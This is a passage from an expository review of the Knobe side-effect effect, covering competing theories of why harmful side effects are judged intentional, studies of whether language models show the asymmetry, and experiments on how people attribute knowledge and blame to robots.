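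The chairman states the same attitude in both versions, so the explanation works only if readers don't fully believe him. They seem not to, because they are more willing to say that he wanted to harm the environment than that he wanted to help it.

If the asymmetry comes from this difference in perceived desire, it should disappear when the desires match. Guglielmo and Malle wrote a version in which the chairman is delighted that his programme will help the environment. Participants thought he wanted to help about as much as the original chairman wanted to harm (average ratings of 3.67 and 3.55), but only 56% said he helped intentionally, while 87% said the original chairman harmed intentionally. Cova reports that later studies found the same result. Desire clearly matters, since only 23% of participants in Knobe's park study said the indifferent chairman helped intentionally. But a 31-point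 gap remains when desire is roughly equal.

Chandra Sripada argued that readers consider the chairman's deeper values as well as his current desires. They see him as a man who doesn't value nature, so harming it fits his character but helping it doesn't. Rose, Livengood and colleagues (2012), who dispute this account in *Deep trouble for the deep self*, describe it as the view that people judge both what the agent's attitude is and whether it is robust.

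Sripada's proposal explains the cases of the terrorist and the woman at the pond well, because each acts against their deeper values. It is less successful at explaining the British students' ratings of people introduced as good. Helping should fit a good person's values better than harming does, but the students still rated the harm as more intentional than the help.

### A Bayesian network with two routes

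In 2012, Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and Scott Ewing combined several of these ideas in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to their effects and each arrow has probabilities attached. Their network links types of mental state to actions and their consequences. An observer can use it to infer what an agent wants from the bottom up, by reasoning from the action back to the desire behind it, as in inverse planning. The observer can also work from the top down, using the agent's character and dispositions to infer what such a person probably wants.

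A smaller network with invented numbers shows how the routes work. Suppose that 30% of chairmen are callous, and that 80% of callous chairmen care little about the environment, compared with 20% of the others. Before knowing anything about a chairman, an observer should put the probability that he cares little at 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Learning that he is callous raises this to 0.80 through the top-down route.

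For the bottom-up route, suppose that 90% of chairmen who care little would start a harmful programme for an ordinary profit, but only 10% of those who care would. Bayes' rule gives

P(cares little | starts it) = (0.9 × 0.38) / (0.9 × 0.38 + 0.1 × 0.62) = 0.85

If the programme helps the environment, 90% of both kinds of chairman would start it, so the observer learns nothing from the decision.

| What the observer knows | Probability that he cares little |
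|---|---|
| Nothing about him | 0.38 |
| He is callous | 0.80 |
| He started the helpful programme for profit | 0.38 |
| He started the harmful programme for profit | 0.85 |
| He is callous and started the harmful programme for profit | 0.97 |
| He started the harmful programme for an unknown reason | 0.52 |

The last row illustrates the prediction that Sloman and his co-authors tested. Suppose there is an even chance that the company needed the programme to avoid bankruptcy, in which case 90% of chairmen who care about the environment would have started it too. The observer can't tell whether the chairman cared little about the environment or had a pressing reason, so in this small network the decision is much weaker evidence of how much he cares. Sloman and his co-authors made the stronger prediction that people use the bottom-up route only when they know the agent's main objective.

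They tested the theory in three experiments, and the results supported it. The model also matched people's judgments of intentionality reasonably well without any free parameters (numbers adjusted to improve the match). That makes the fit more impressive than a similar fit would be for the 2015 permissibility formula, whose parameters were estimated from the answers it was meant to explain.

The network includes both character and action, so it can combine Sripada's proposal with Uttich and Lombrozo's. But it uses character and action alike to infer what the agent desires. If desire were all that mattered, people should have given similar answers about the delighted chairman and the original one.

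### Different standards for harm and help

In another group of explanations, the chairman's attitude may be the same in both stories, but people compare it with different standards.

Richard Holton's standards are norms about what people ought to do. He argued in 2010 that you break a norm intentionally if you break it knowingly, but you follow one intentionally only if it guides you, so that you would have acted differently if it had required something else. A driver who sees a speed limit sign and speeds past it intentionally breaks the limit, but a driver whose old van can't exceed the limit doesn't intentionally obey it. Similarly, the chairman who harms the environment knowingly breaks a norm against harming it, but the chairman who helps the environment isn't guided by a norm in favour of helping it.

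This asymmetry in how we talk about norms seems real, and it also explains the terrorist case, since the terrorist saves people but isn't guided by any duty to save them. But it is hard to say which norm a chairperson breaks by selling less in New Jersey. The woman at the pond is a different problem because she knowingly makes children sad. Holton could reply that no norm forbids this when the alternative is an infestation, but then we need a way to decide which norms apply without relying on what people call intentional.

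Knobe has changed his explanation. He first proposed that the concept of intentional action exists to help us assign praise and blame. On this view, foreseeing a bad outcome is enough for blame, but people earn praise for a good outcome only by trying to bring it about, so the concept has a different test for each. The woman at the pond is a counterexample, since she foresaw a bad outcome but most people said she did not bring it about intentionally.

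In 2009, Knobe and Philip Pettit replaced the two tests with a variable threshold. They compared "intentionally" to "cold". At 20°C, a cup of coffee is cold but a beer is not, because we expect coffee to be warmer. Similarly, people call an outcome intentional only if the agent's attitude towards it is at least as favourable as they think it should be.

We can illustrate this with invented numbers, from −5 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour). The last column gives the experimental results.

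| Story | Expected attitude | Agent's attitude | Threshold reached? | Said "intentionally" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman harms the environment | −3 | 0 | Yes | 82% |
| Chairman helps the environment | 3 | 0 | No | 23% |
| Delighted chairman helps | 3 | 4 | Yes | 56% |
| Terrorist saves the Americans | 3 | −4 | No | 23% |
| Woman saddens the children | −3 | −4 | No | A minority |

Pettit and Knobe's rule matches the majority answer in every row. It also fits Joe's smoothie if we expect customers to mind paying more and to like free cups. Cova reports that in studies that matched the agent's attitude across harm and help, people's moral expectations statistically accounted for the remaining difference. Pettit and Knobe can also apply their idea to similar asymmetries in whether people say the chairman wanted, decided on or was in favour of the side effect, because it isn't specific to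 the word "intentionally".

But the threshold concerns only the agent's attitude, so it doesn't explain why luck makes a marksman's shot seem less intentional. To explain that, we have to consider how the attitude is connected to the outcome.

### Whether the outcome depends on the attitude

Quillien and German explain the asymmetry with the same causal definition they apply to lucky shots. People think a chairman ought to care about the environment, so when they consider whether his attitude caused the harm, they mostly imagine chairmen who do care.

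Suppose someone imagines ten chairmen, eight who oppose harming the environment and two who are indifferent. In the harm story, the eight stop the programme and the two proceed, so whether the environment suffers depends entirely on the chairman's attitude. In the help story, the eight have no reason to object, so all ten proceed and the environment benefits regardless of the chairman's attitude.

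We can also calculate the correlation used earlier for Jake's rifle shot. In the harm story, indifference and harm always occur together, so the correlation is 1. In the help story it is undefined, because the outcome never varies. We can avoid this by imagining ten more chairmen with the same mix of attitudes whose programmes would make no money, so even the indifferent ones don't start them.

| Imagined chairmen | Indifferent, programme starts | Indifferent, doesn't start | Caring, starts | Caring, doesn't start | Correlation |
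|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 2 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 0.67 |
| Help | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Help, and caring chairmen don't need a profit | 2 | 2 | 16 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Harm, but most chairmen are indifferent | 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.41 |

In the third row, indifference makes help less likely, so it would be natural to say the chairman helped the environment in spite of his attitude. The last row shows the effect of norms. If people imagine mostly indifferent chairmen, the correlation falls from 0.67 to 0.41, so the asymmetry should be weaker among people who don't expect company bosses to care about nature.

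The same reasoning applies to the two kinds of regret. A chairman who regretted the harm more would have given up the profit, so the harm depended on how little he cared. The woman had to deal with the mosquitoes, and would probably have filled in the pond however much she cared about the children. The terrorist would also have acted the same way if he had liked Americans, because he wanted to save his son.

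The delighted chairman fits this explanation less well. He would presumably have started the programme for the profit alone, so his delight should make little difference, but 56% of participants said he helped intentionally. They may have thought that his delight contributed to the decision. Researchers could check this by asking them.

Quillien and German tested the explanation in their fourth study by giving each of 198 people one of the two chairman stories. Participants first rated, from 1 to 9, whether the fact that the chairman doesn't care about the environment caused it to be harmed or helped. They then rated whether he harmed or helped it intentionally.

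| Average agreement | Harm | Help | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| His not caring caused the outcome | 7.23 | 4.42 | 2.81 |
| He brought it about intentionally | 7.26 | 3.06 | 4.20 |

Causal judgments therefore show the asymmetry too, but it is smaller. Quillien and German concede that they could have predicted this without their theory, because many other judgments show a similar pattern. Also, the causal question always came first, which may have led participants to think about the second question in causal terms.

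### Two votes for new computers

Their fifth study is a more demanding test. A two-member university committee considers a professor's request for new computers. Mr A almost always votes yes and Mr B almost always votes no, but this time both vote yes and she gets the money. In one version the request needs both votes, and in the other it needs only one. Mr B breaks a statistical norm by voting in a way that is unusual for him, but neither man does anything wrong.

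To see what the causal account predicts, suppose that Mr A votes yes nine times out of ten and Mr B one time in ten, independently of each other. If the request needs both votes, it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and almost everything depends on Mr B. The correlation between his vote and the funding is

(0.09 − 0.1 × 0.09) / √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.09 × 0.91) = 0.94

and the correlation for Mr A is only 0.10. If one vote is enough, the numbers swap, because Mr A nearly always secures the money without help. The table compares these correlations with participants' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

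| | Both votes needed, Mr A | Both votes needed, Mr B | One vote enough, Mr A | One vote enough, Mr B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated correlation | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| His wanting it caused the funding | 4.58 | 5.57 | 4.95 | 4.20 |
| He intentionally gave her the computers | 5.22 | 5.67 | 5.39 | 4.83 |

Participants rated the unusual vote as more intentional when the request needed both votes, and as less intentional when one was enough. This is hard to explain if breaking a norm generally makes an action seem more intentional.

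This is a particular problem for Uttich and Lombrozo's explanation, because Quillien and German also asked whether each vote showed that the funding was important to the person who cast it. Participants thought Mr B's vote showed this more than Mr A's (average ratings of 6.07 and 4.49), and the size of the difference didn't depend on the voting rule. If people judged intentionality by what an action reveals, Mr B should have had the higher intentionality rating under both rules.

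Alternatively, participants may have taken "gave her the computers" to mean only that the man's vote led to the funding, regardless of what he wanted. Quillien and German tested this by describing committee members who couldn't have known that their votes might fund anyone. Participants agreed that these votes caused the professor to get the computers, but not that the members gave them to her.

Intentionality ratings differed by only about half a point, and the researchers excluded nearly a third of the people they recruited, mostly for failing comprehension questions. But their experiment with brain chips and air conditioning produced a similar result. In it, one worker's wish was enough to cool the room, and participants thought a worker who is always sensitive to heat cooled it more intentionally (4.90) than one who usually doesn't mind (3.55).

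Both men in the committee story vote in order to fund the request, so the story has no side effect. It therefore supports the causal account of "intentionally" in general, but is only indirect evidence for that account's explanation of the chairman story. A case in which someone causes a harm that another person's decision would have caused anyway would connect the two stories, but these experiments didn't test one.

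### Reversing the effect

If people compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, changing the alternative should change their judgments. In *Contextual dependence of the Knobe effect*, Houlihan, Xiao and Phillips (2024) tested this in several preregistered studies with 200 people each. In each of their eight stories, an agent chooses one of two actions for a selfish purpose, knowing its side effect but not caring about it. They varied whether the side effect was good or bad, whether the action broke a norm, and whether things would have turned out well or badly if the agent had done nothing.

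When the agent broke a norm and things would have turned out well without the agent, participants showed the usual pattern of giving the agent a larger causal role in bad side effects than in good ones. But they gave the agent a larger role in the good side effects when the agent followed the norm and things would have turned out badly without the agent.

The example of Sam's neighbours shows why this makes sense. It is natural to say that Sam's mowing caused them to catch their flight if they had forgotten to set an alarm and would otherwise have missed it, but not if their alarm was about to ring anyway.

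Houlihan and colleagues report ratings, from 0 to 100, of whether the agent *caused* the side effect, so their results don't show that judgments of intentional action also reverse. The causal account predicts a reversal only if the outcome depended on the agent's attitude, and not just on the action. Sam may have caused his neighbours to catch their flight, but he would have mowed whether or not he cared about their flight, so we should still hesitate to say that he helped them intentionally.

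### One explanation for many judgments

Breaking a norm affects many judgments besides those about intention. Kirfel and Phillips describe a captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm to keep his ship afloat. If the cargo is his wife's art collection, people tend to say that he was forced to do it. If he knows that stowaways are hiding in the cargo, people are much less willing to say this, although the ship is in the same danger.

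Researchers have explained many of these effects separately. The trade-off explanation of "intentionally", for instance, doesn't obviously apply to "forced". Others have proposed general explanations, either that people adjust all these judgments to justify blame or that the judgments all depend on which alternatives people consider.

Kirfel and Phillips looked for signs of a shared process by repeating 12 earlier studies of judgments about causation, freedom, happiness, attitudes and other topics. They added versions in which the agent didn't know about the norm violation. The captain, for example, might not know that the stowaways are there. Across the judgments, the effect of breaking a norm depended largely on whether the agent knew about the violation. Participants were also less likely to consider what the agent could have done instead when the agent didn't know.

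This favours a general explanation, since it would be a coincidence if ignorance had the same influence on so many unrelated processes, but it doesn't identify which general explanation is right. The blame explanation could also account for the result, because ignorance makes people less blameworthy and supporters of that explanation argue that moral disapproval determines which alternatives people think about. For intentional action, nearly every theory predicts that ignorance matters, because a captain who doesn't know about the stowaways doesn't foresee their deaths, reveals nothing about his attitude to them and doesn't knowingly break a norm.

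A general explanation also has to cover the similar asymmetry in judgments of what the chairman *knew*. Quillien and German's definition doesn't do this by itself, because he knows about the effect regardless of how much he cares about it. If which alternatives people consider affects their judgments of knowledge, it must do so other than through the causal role of his attitude.

### Bias, inference or part of the concept

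The explanations differ on whether people who call the harm intentional are making a mistake. If blame distorts their judgment, they are misapplying the concept of intentional action and would apply it better when calmer. If they are inferring the chairman's attitude from his decision, they are reasoning well, and the concept can be morally neutral. If the concept includes a moral standard, as Knobe and Pettit think, people are applying it correctly.

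Machery doubts that philosophers can settle whether the asymmetry belongs to the concept, because they disagree about what having a concept involves. On one theory, every judgment people make with a concept helps determine what the concept is, even a judgment distorted by blame. On a second, no judgments do, because having a concept depends on its connection to the thing it stands for. On a third, only some judgments do, but there is no agreed way to tell which. Machery recommends studying the processes behind people's answers instead.

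The evidence is against explaining the asymmetry by bias alone or by inference alone. The asymmetry appears even where people assign no more blame than praise, and it remains when the agent seems to want the harm and the benefit equally. Bias may still contribute. *Individual Differences, Judgment Biases, and Theory-of-Mind* reports that judgments of the side effects varied with participants' extraversion and changed with priming, in which people are first exposed to something that might influence their answers. However, the much larger German survey found no detectable effect of personality.

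The causal account fits the widest range of cases. It suggests that the asymmetry is part of how the concept of intentional action normally works, even though morality isn't part of its definition. Moral norms affect which versions of the chairman people imagine, just as statistical norms affect which versions of a forest they imagine, and few people would call it a bias to attribute a forest fire to lightning rather than oxygen. It is less obvious that observers should let their own values influence a judgment about someone else's mind, and Hindriks would say they shouldn't.

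One experiment could distinguish the three possibilities better than existing experiments do. Participants would learn exactly how much the chairman cares, for instance that he would give up at most $1,000 of profit to prevent the harm or secure the benefit. They would have to report this correctly before continuing. In some versions, only the chairman's approval could start the programme. In others, a colleague who approves almost everything could also start it alone, and both of them approve. Some participants would also learn an irrelevant bad fact about the chairman, such as that he cheats on his taxes.

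If people are only inferring the chairman's attitude, telling them what it is should remove the difference between harm and help. If they are justifying blame, the tax fraud should make the harm seem more intentional. If the causal account is right, the difference should remain when only the chairman's approval counts and shrink when the colleague's approval would have been enough, even among people who blame the chairman equally in both cases. The researchers could then show everyone the harm and help stories side by side and let them revise their answers. People who think the difference is a mistake should change their answers to remove it.

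## Do language models judge intentions as people do?

Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, much of it about what people did and why. Developers then usually train them further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of their output. Models could plausibly pick up human habits of judgment from this training, such as calling harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones.

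Some psychologists have proposed using language models as stand-ins for human participants, which only makes sense if the models answer as people do. Developers also use language models to review the conduct of other AI systems. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gave a language model both the record of an AI agent's actions and access to the environment the agent had changed. In two test environments, combining judgments from the two sources caught 94% of confirmed harms, compared with 53% for judgments based on the record alone. The judge was designed to detect harm, not intention, but a reviewer who learns that an agent deleted a customer's files will also want to know whether it meant to. A judge with the side-effect asymmetry might answer that question differently depending on how much the customer lost.

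### Harm and help in three families of models

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tests the asymmetry most directly. It uses two versions each of three models that anyone can download, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The pretrained version has only learned to predict the next piece of text, while the finetuned version has been trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

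The models read 80 short scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally. Each version rated every scenario 283 times, to match the number of participants in an earlier human study. The human averages in the table come from a smaller study, in which 22 people answered questions about 20 of the scenarios.

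| | Harmful side effect | Helpful side effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |
| Llama, pretrained | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama, finetuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral, pretrained | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral, finetuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma, pretrained | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma, finetuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |

All three finetuned versions show a clear asymmetry, but only Gemma has a larger difference than people do. The differences for Llama and Mistral are about half the human one, partly because these models also rate *helpful* side effects as fairly intentional. Raimondi and colleagues still take the asymmetry as support for the view that language models often amplify human biases. A larger Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, had a difference of 6.07, nearly twice the human figure. Larger models don't always show a larger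 asymmetry, though, since a Llama model with one billion parameters had a slightly larger difference (1.70) than the one with eight billion.

The small differences in the pretrained versions are harder to interpret. A model that hasn't learned to answer questions may produce nearly arbitrary numbers. If it picked whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random, its average over 40 scenarios would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of √10 / √40 = 0.5. The pretrained versions' averages varied by about 0.6, but this doesn't prove that their ratings were noise, because finetuned Gemma's ratings of helpful side effects varied just as much. Adding scenarios with obvious answers, such as a man who trips and a man who pushes, would help show whether they were. If a pretrained model rated those two alike, its failure to distinguish harm from help would be only weak evidence about how it judges intentions.

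Raimondi and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry is already latent in the pretraining text and that finetuning brings it out by rewarding consistent judgments.

### What layer patching shows

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. In the finetuned models, the activations for harmful and helpful scenarios differed most in the middle and later layers, while in the pretrained models they hardly differed in any layer.

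Raimondi and colleagues used layer patching to test whether particular layers matter. They ran a scenario through the pretrained and finetuned versions of a model, replaced the finetuned version's activations at one layer with the pretrained version's, and let the remaining finetuned layers compute the output. They repeated this for each layer. At the most effective layer, patching reduced the difference between harm and help to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma.

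They conclude that the bias sits in a specific set of layers and that patching one critical layer removes it. However, the activations at a layer depend on all the layers before it. Patching Llama at layer 11, as in one test, is therefore equivalent to running the first 11 layers of the pretrained version and then the later layers of the finetuned one. The result shows that the later layers don't produce the asymmetry without finetuning's changes to the first 11. The relevant changes could be in any of those 11 layers, and the later layers may be needed too, so the test doesn't show that layer 11 produces the asymmetry.

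A difference of zero may also mean that the patched model has stopped telling the scenarios apart, not that it has lost a bias. All 80 scenarios concern side effects, so they don't test whether the model still distinguishes deliberate harm from an accident. Raimondi and colleagues checked four general benchmarks, and average scores fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. But Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 56% to 46%, close to the pretrained version's 43%. The patch seems to have undone some of Mistral's other finetuning as well.

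The activations may partly reflect vocabulary, since a story about killing babies contains different words from one about helping them. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) raises this problem for 14 open models. A component that changes a moral answer may respond to moral content, to evaluation of any kind, including etiquette, or only to a cue word. One remedy would be to use stories like the British ones described earlier, in which the same side effect falls on either sympathetic or unsympathetic people. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a more targeted intervention, which looks for directions in a model's activations that correspond to factors such as intention and foreknowledge, then tests whether strengthening them raises the model's ratings of blame. This test can fail in more informative ways than a test of whether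 a patch removes a difference.

### Means, side effects and permissibility

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgments of intention and permissibility with those of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. GPT-4 wrote the stories from templates. The stories varied in whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acted or failed to prevent someone else from acting, which gave eight conditions. One hundred people and both models rated ten scenarios.

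People rated harm as less permissible and more intended when it was a means rather than a side effect. They also rated avoidable harm as less permissible and more intended than unavoidable harm, and avoidability affected permissibility more than twice as much as whether the harm was a means. Both models showed these patterns on average. The models matched people less well on intention than on permissibility, because they often gave a neutral answer instead of a judgment or gave the lowest possible intention rating.

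The stories may have weakened the effect of means. In one, the architect Noor renovates a park, which temporarily deprives residents of it and disappoints them. The story presents this as a means to better facilities, but the residents' disappointment does nothing to improve the park, and Noor would presumably renovate it even if nobody minded. Their disappointment is therefore a side effect by the counterfactual test. GPT-4 also failed to distinguish means from side effects reliably when it wrote both versions of a story at once, so the researchers had to generate them separately. A model can evidently give roughly the same ratings as people without being able to write stories that reliably separate means from side effects.

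Researchers have tested more recent models on permissibility but not on intention. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. All five judged it permissible to divert the trolley in the classic case. They were unanimous on 79 scenarios, but on the other 21, which included versions of the footbridge case, their agreement was close to chance. Letting the models reason before answering changed between 1% and 9% of their verdicts. Madur did not collect answers from people, so the study does not show whether the models' judgments match ours.

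As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the leading models on the chairman story or on intention in the trolley cases. The results for Llama, Mistral and Gemma come from small models well behind the best current ones, and may not hold for the leading models.

### Famous stories and changed words

A model can give the standard answer to a famous story because it has read about the story. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) includes a set of notes for a language model to use on a test of causal judgment. The notes name the "Knobe effect" and give the usual answers about a CEO who harms or helps the environment. Their rule is that people cause harmful side effects intentionally if they foresee them and don't care. The notes also list a hunter who knowingly scares an eagle while shooting a deer, with the answer that he did *not* scare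 it intentionally, but they don't explain the exception. Someone who had learned only these notes would do well on the chairman story but have little idea how to answer the one about Sam's mower.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, rebuilt 12 classic experiments, including Knobe's, and found that models usually recognised them but often failed to show the human effects. Paraphrasing the tasks and removing identifying details changed the agreement scores by at most 5.2 percentage points. But *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that some classic effects appear only if the prompt names the experiment. Memory probably contributes more to some effects than others, so these findings don't rule it out as an explanation for how models respond to the chairman story.

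Changing a familiar story is a better check than asking whether the model recognizes it. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 moral scenarios by altering a word or two in each. In one, a man cuts off a local elder's beard "to shave him" instead of "to shame him", so only his purpose changes. People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48 on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82.

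The four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but only at 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. The changes moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, and those of Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, by 1.25. These models are old, and stronger ones may well distinguish shaming from shaving. But the experiment shows why a high correlation on published stories is weak evidence that a model takes purposes into account.

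Models can also react to changes that shouldn't matter. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) asked four OpenAI models about the trolley and footbridge cases in several ways, for instance by swapping "Yes or No" for "No or Yes", or by describing the case instead of assuming that the model knew it. The effects of the wording ranged from 69 to 100 percentage points. The newer models in Madur's study gave the same verdict to at least nine out of ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios, but the question format stayed the same. Anyone using a model to judge intentions would need to vary both the story and the answer format.

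### Matching the average and matching the spread

The earliest of these studies, *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023), ran 14 of the *Many Labs 2* experiments on GPT-3.5, about a thousand times each. In six of them, including the chairman and trolley experiments, the answers to a key question varied so little that the planned analysis was impossible.

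Language models can exaggerate differences between conditions when their answers vary less than people's. In Knobe's park study, the gap between the harm and help versions of the chairman story was 59 percentage points. A model that always gave the majority's answer would say "yes" 100% of the time for harm and 0% for help, a gap of 100 points. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) reran eight studies on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. The models often exaggerated effects found in people, partly because their answers varied less.

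The missing variation matters for open questions such as whether everyone means the same thing by "intentionally". A model that reproduced people's average answer perfectly would not help answer that question, because the evidence lies in how individuals differ. Raising the randomness setting makes a model's answers vary more, but not necessarily for the same reasons as people's.

Describing an imaginary participant to the model hasn't solved the problem either. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same 12 experiments, tested ten models, mostly smaller ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the reverse. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size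 of the human effect. Adding an age, gender and occupation improved agreement slightly on average, while adding a life story helped with some effects and hurt with others. The scores combine Knobe's experiment with others, so they are weak evidence about the side-effect asymmetry itself.

A model's answer also depends on whose judgment the prompt requests. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models about someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, colleague, friend or relative. The models nearly always answered that reporting the crime was right, but predicted that people would report it much less often, especially if the culprit was close to them. A researcher who wants to know what people would say about the chairman should therefore ask the model to predict their answers, since its own verdict may differ.

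### Combining language models with inverse planning

Language models can also supply parts of an inverse-planning model instead of judging intentions by themselves. In BIP-ALM, an early system of this kind, researchers specified by hand what an agent might believe and want. Its successor, LIMP, expresses those possible beliefs and desires in ordinary language. According to *Who Knows What* (2026), both systems assume that the agent is looking for objects in a household-like setting, which limits their use elsewhere.

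*AutoToM* (2025) describes a more general system. Given a story and a question, the system chooses which mental states to represent. A language model proposes possible beliefs or goals and estimates how likely the observed behaviour would be under each, and the system combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. It outperformed the alternatives in the paper's tests, but it sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, overlooks a mental state that matters, or misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar.

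Such errors can change the conclusion. Suppose an observer assigns a prior probability of 0.1 to Sam mowing to wake his neighbours and 0.9 to his mowing only to tidy the lawn. A language model estimates that, after last night's party, Sam would mow at seven with probability 0.4 if he wanted to wake them and 0.05 if he only wanted a tidy lawn. The probability that he is mowing to wake them is then (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.47. If the model had estimated 0.2 instead of 0.4, the probability would be 0.31. The observer can at least see and dispute the model's estimate, which is harder when a language model simply outputs a rating.

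A language model could draw an influence diagram from a description of Sam's mowing, and a planner could then run the counterfactual test on the diagram to sort the effects into means and side effects. GPT-4's trouble with Noor's park suggests that drawing the diagram would be the step most likely to go wrong, at least for older models. Even with a correct diagram, the system would identify what Sam was aiming at, but it would not show the side-effect asymmetry unless someone built it in. It would therefore be a poor substitute for survey participants, but it might be better at judging what another AI system was trying to do.

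## Do people attribute intentions to AI systems as they do to other people?

Suppose Sam buys a robot mower that chooses its own hours, and it starts at seven on a Sunday. The neighbours can ask, as they did about Sam, whether the robot knew they would wake, whether it woke them intentionally and whether it deserves blame. They can also blame Sam, or the company that built the robot. Experiments on AI agents have mostly measured people's judgments of knowledge, causation and blame, and very few have measured judgments of intention.

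### One story, three kinds of agent

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 Americans a story much like the one about the chairman. Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser to increase the yield, although it pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. The outcome also varies. Either a dry season makes the pollution severe and many people fall ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody falls ill.

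Each participant read one of the 12 versions and answered on seven-point scales. The table shows how much each factor affected the answers. Each percentage is the variation that the factor explains, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains.

| Judgment | Whether Jarvis knew | What kind of agent Jarvis was | Whether people fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action was wrong | 19% | 0.1% | 2% |
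| Jarvis deserves blame | 22% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Jarvis knew | 57% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Jarvis wanted to pollute | 13% | 1% | 0% |

People judged the action more wrong when Jarvis foresaw the pollution, whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. They also agreed more strongly that Jarvis wanted to pollute, but average agreement stayed below the midpoint of the scale for all three.

Blame differed more. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They even blamed the robot that knew about the pollution less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real harm, people look for a human to hold responsible. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047) and wasn't significant when the robot didn't know (p = 0.078).

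An early version of Stuart and Kneer's paper also lists a question about whether Jarvis polluted the groundwater *intentionally*, but it gives no results, and the published version omits the question. The evidence about lying is better. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) found that people attributed an intention to deceive to a robot as readily as to a human. But a liar aims to deceive, so this result is little evidence of how people judge side effects.

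### Do people mean it literally?

People say that a car "wants" to change lanes without believing that it has desires. To test whether "knew" was a similar figure of speech, Stuart and Kneer showed participants four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" about it (in quotation marks), had information about it, or was aware of it. If people meant "knew" only metaphorically for the robot, they should have preferred the statement with quotation marks or the one about having information for the robot but not for the employee, but they showed no such preference.

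This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the story included the words "Jarvis knows this" and participants may simply have been repeating what they had read. They also hardly distinguished between the statements. In the robot versions, ratings of "knew" with and without quotation marks correlated at 0.97, so many participants may not have noticed the quotation marks or thought about what they implied.

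An experiment by Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, varied what a robot could understand. Its 347 participants read that the robot, Jarvis, was aware of a 20% chance that a fertiliser would cause pollution and used it anyway. The simplest robot had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar", but not "pollution" or "human health". The second had all of these concepts, could converse and could form hypotheses about what people were thinking. The third also had something like emotions, having learned "distress" from experiences such as a low battery.

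Participants rated whether Jarvis knew that the fertiliser would put people's health at risk. Kneer and Stuart treated this as a measure of recklessness, which in law means knowingly taking a substantial risk of harm. The simplest robot received much lower ratings for recklessness and blame than the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. So people don't say a machine "knew" about a risk just because it stores the relevant number. Kneer and Stuart conclude that a robot has to understand minds before people will blame it, but the second robot had both that ability and the concept of human health, while the simplest had neither, so either could explain the higher ratings.

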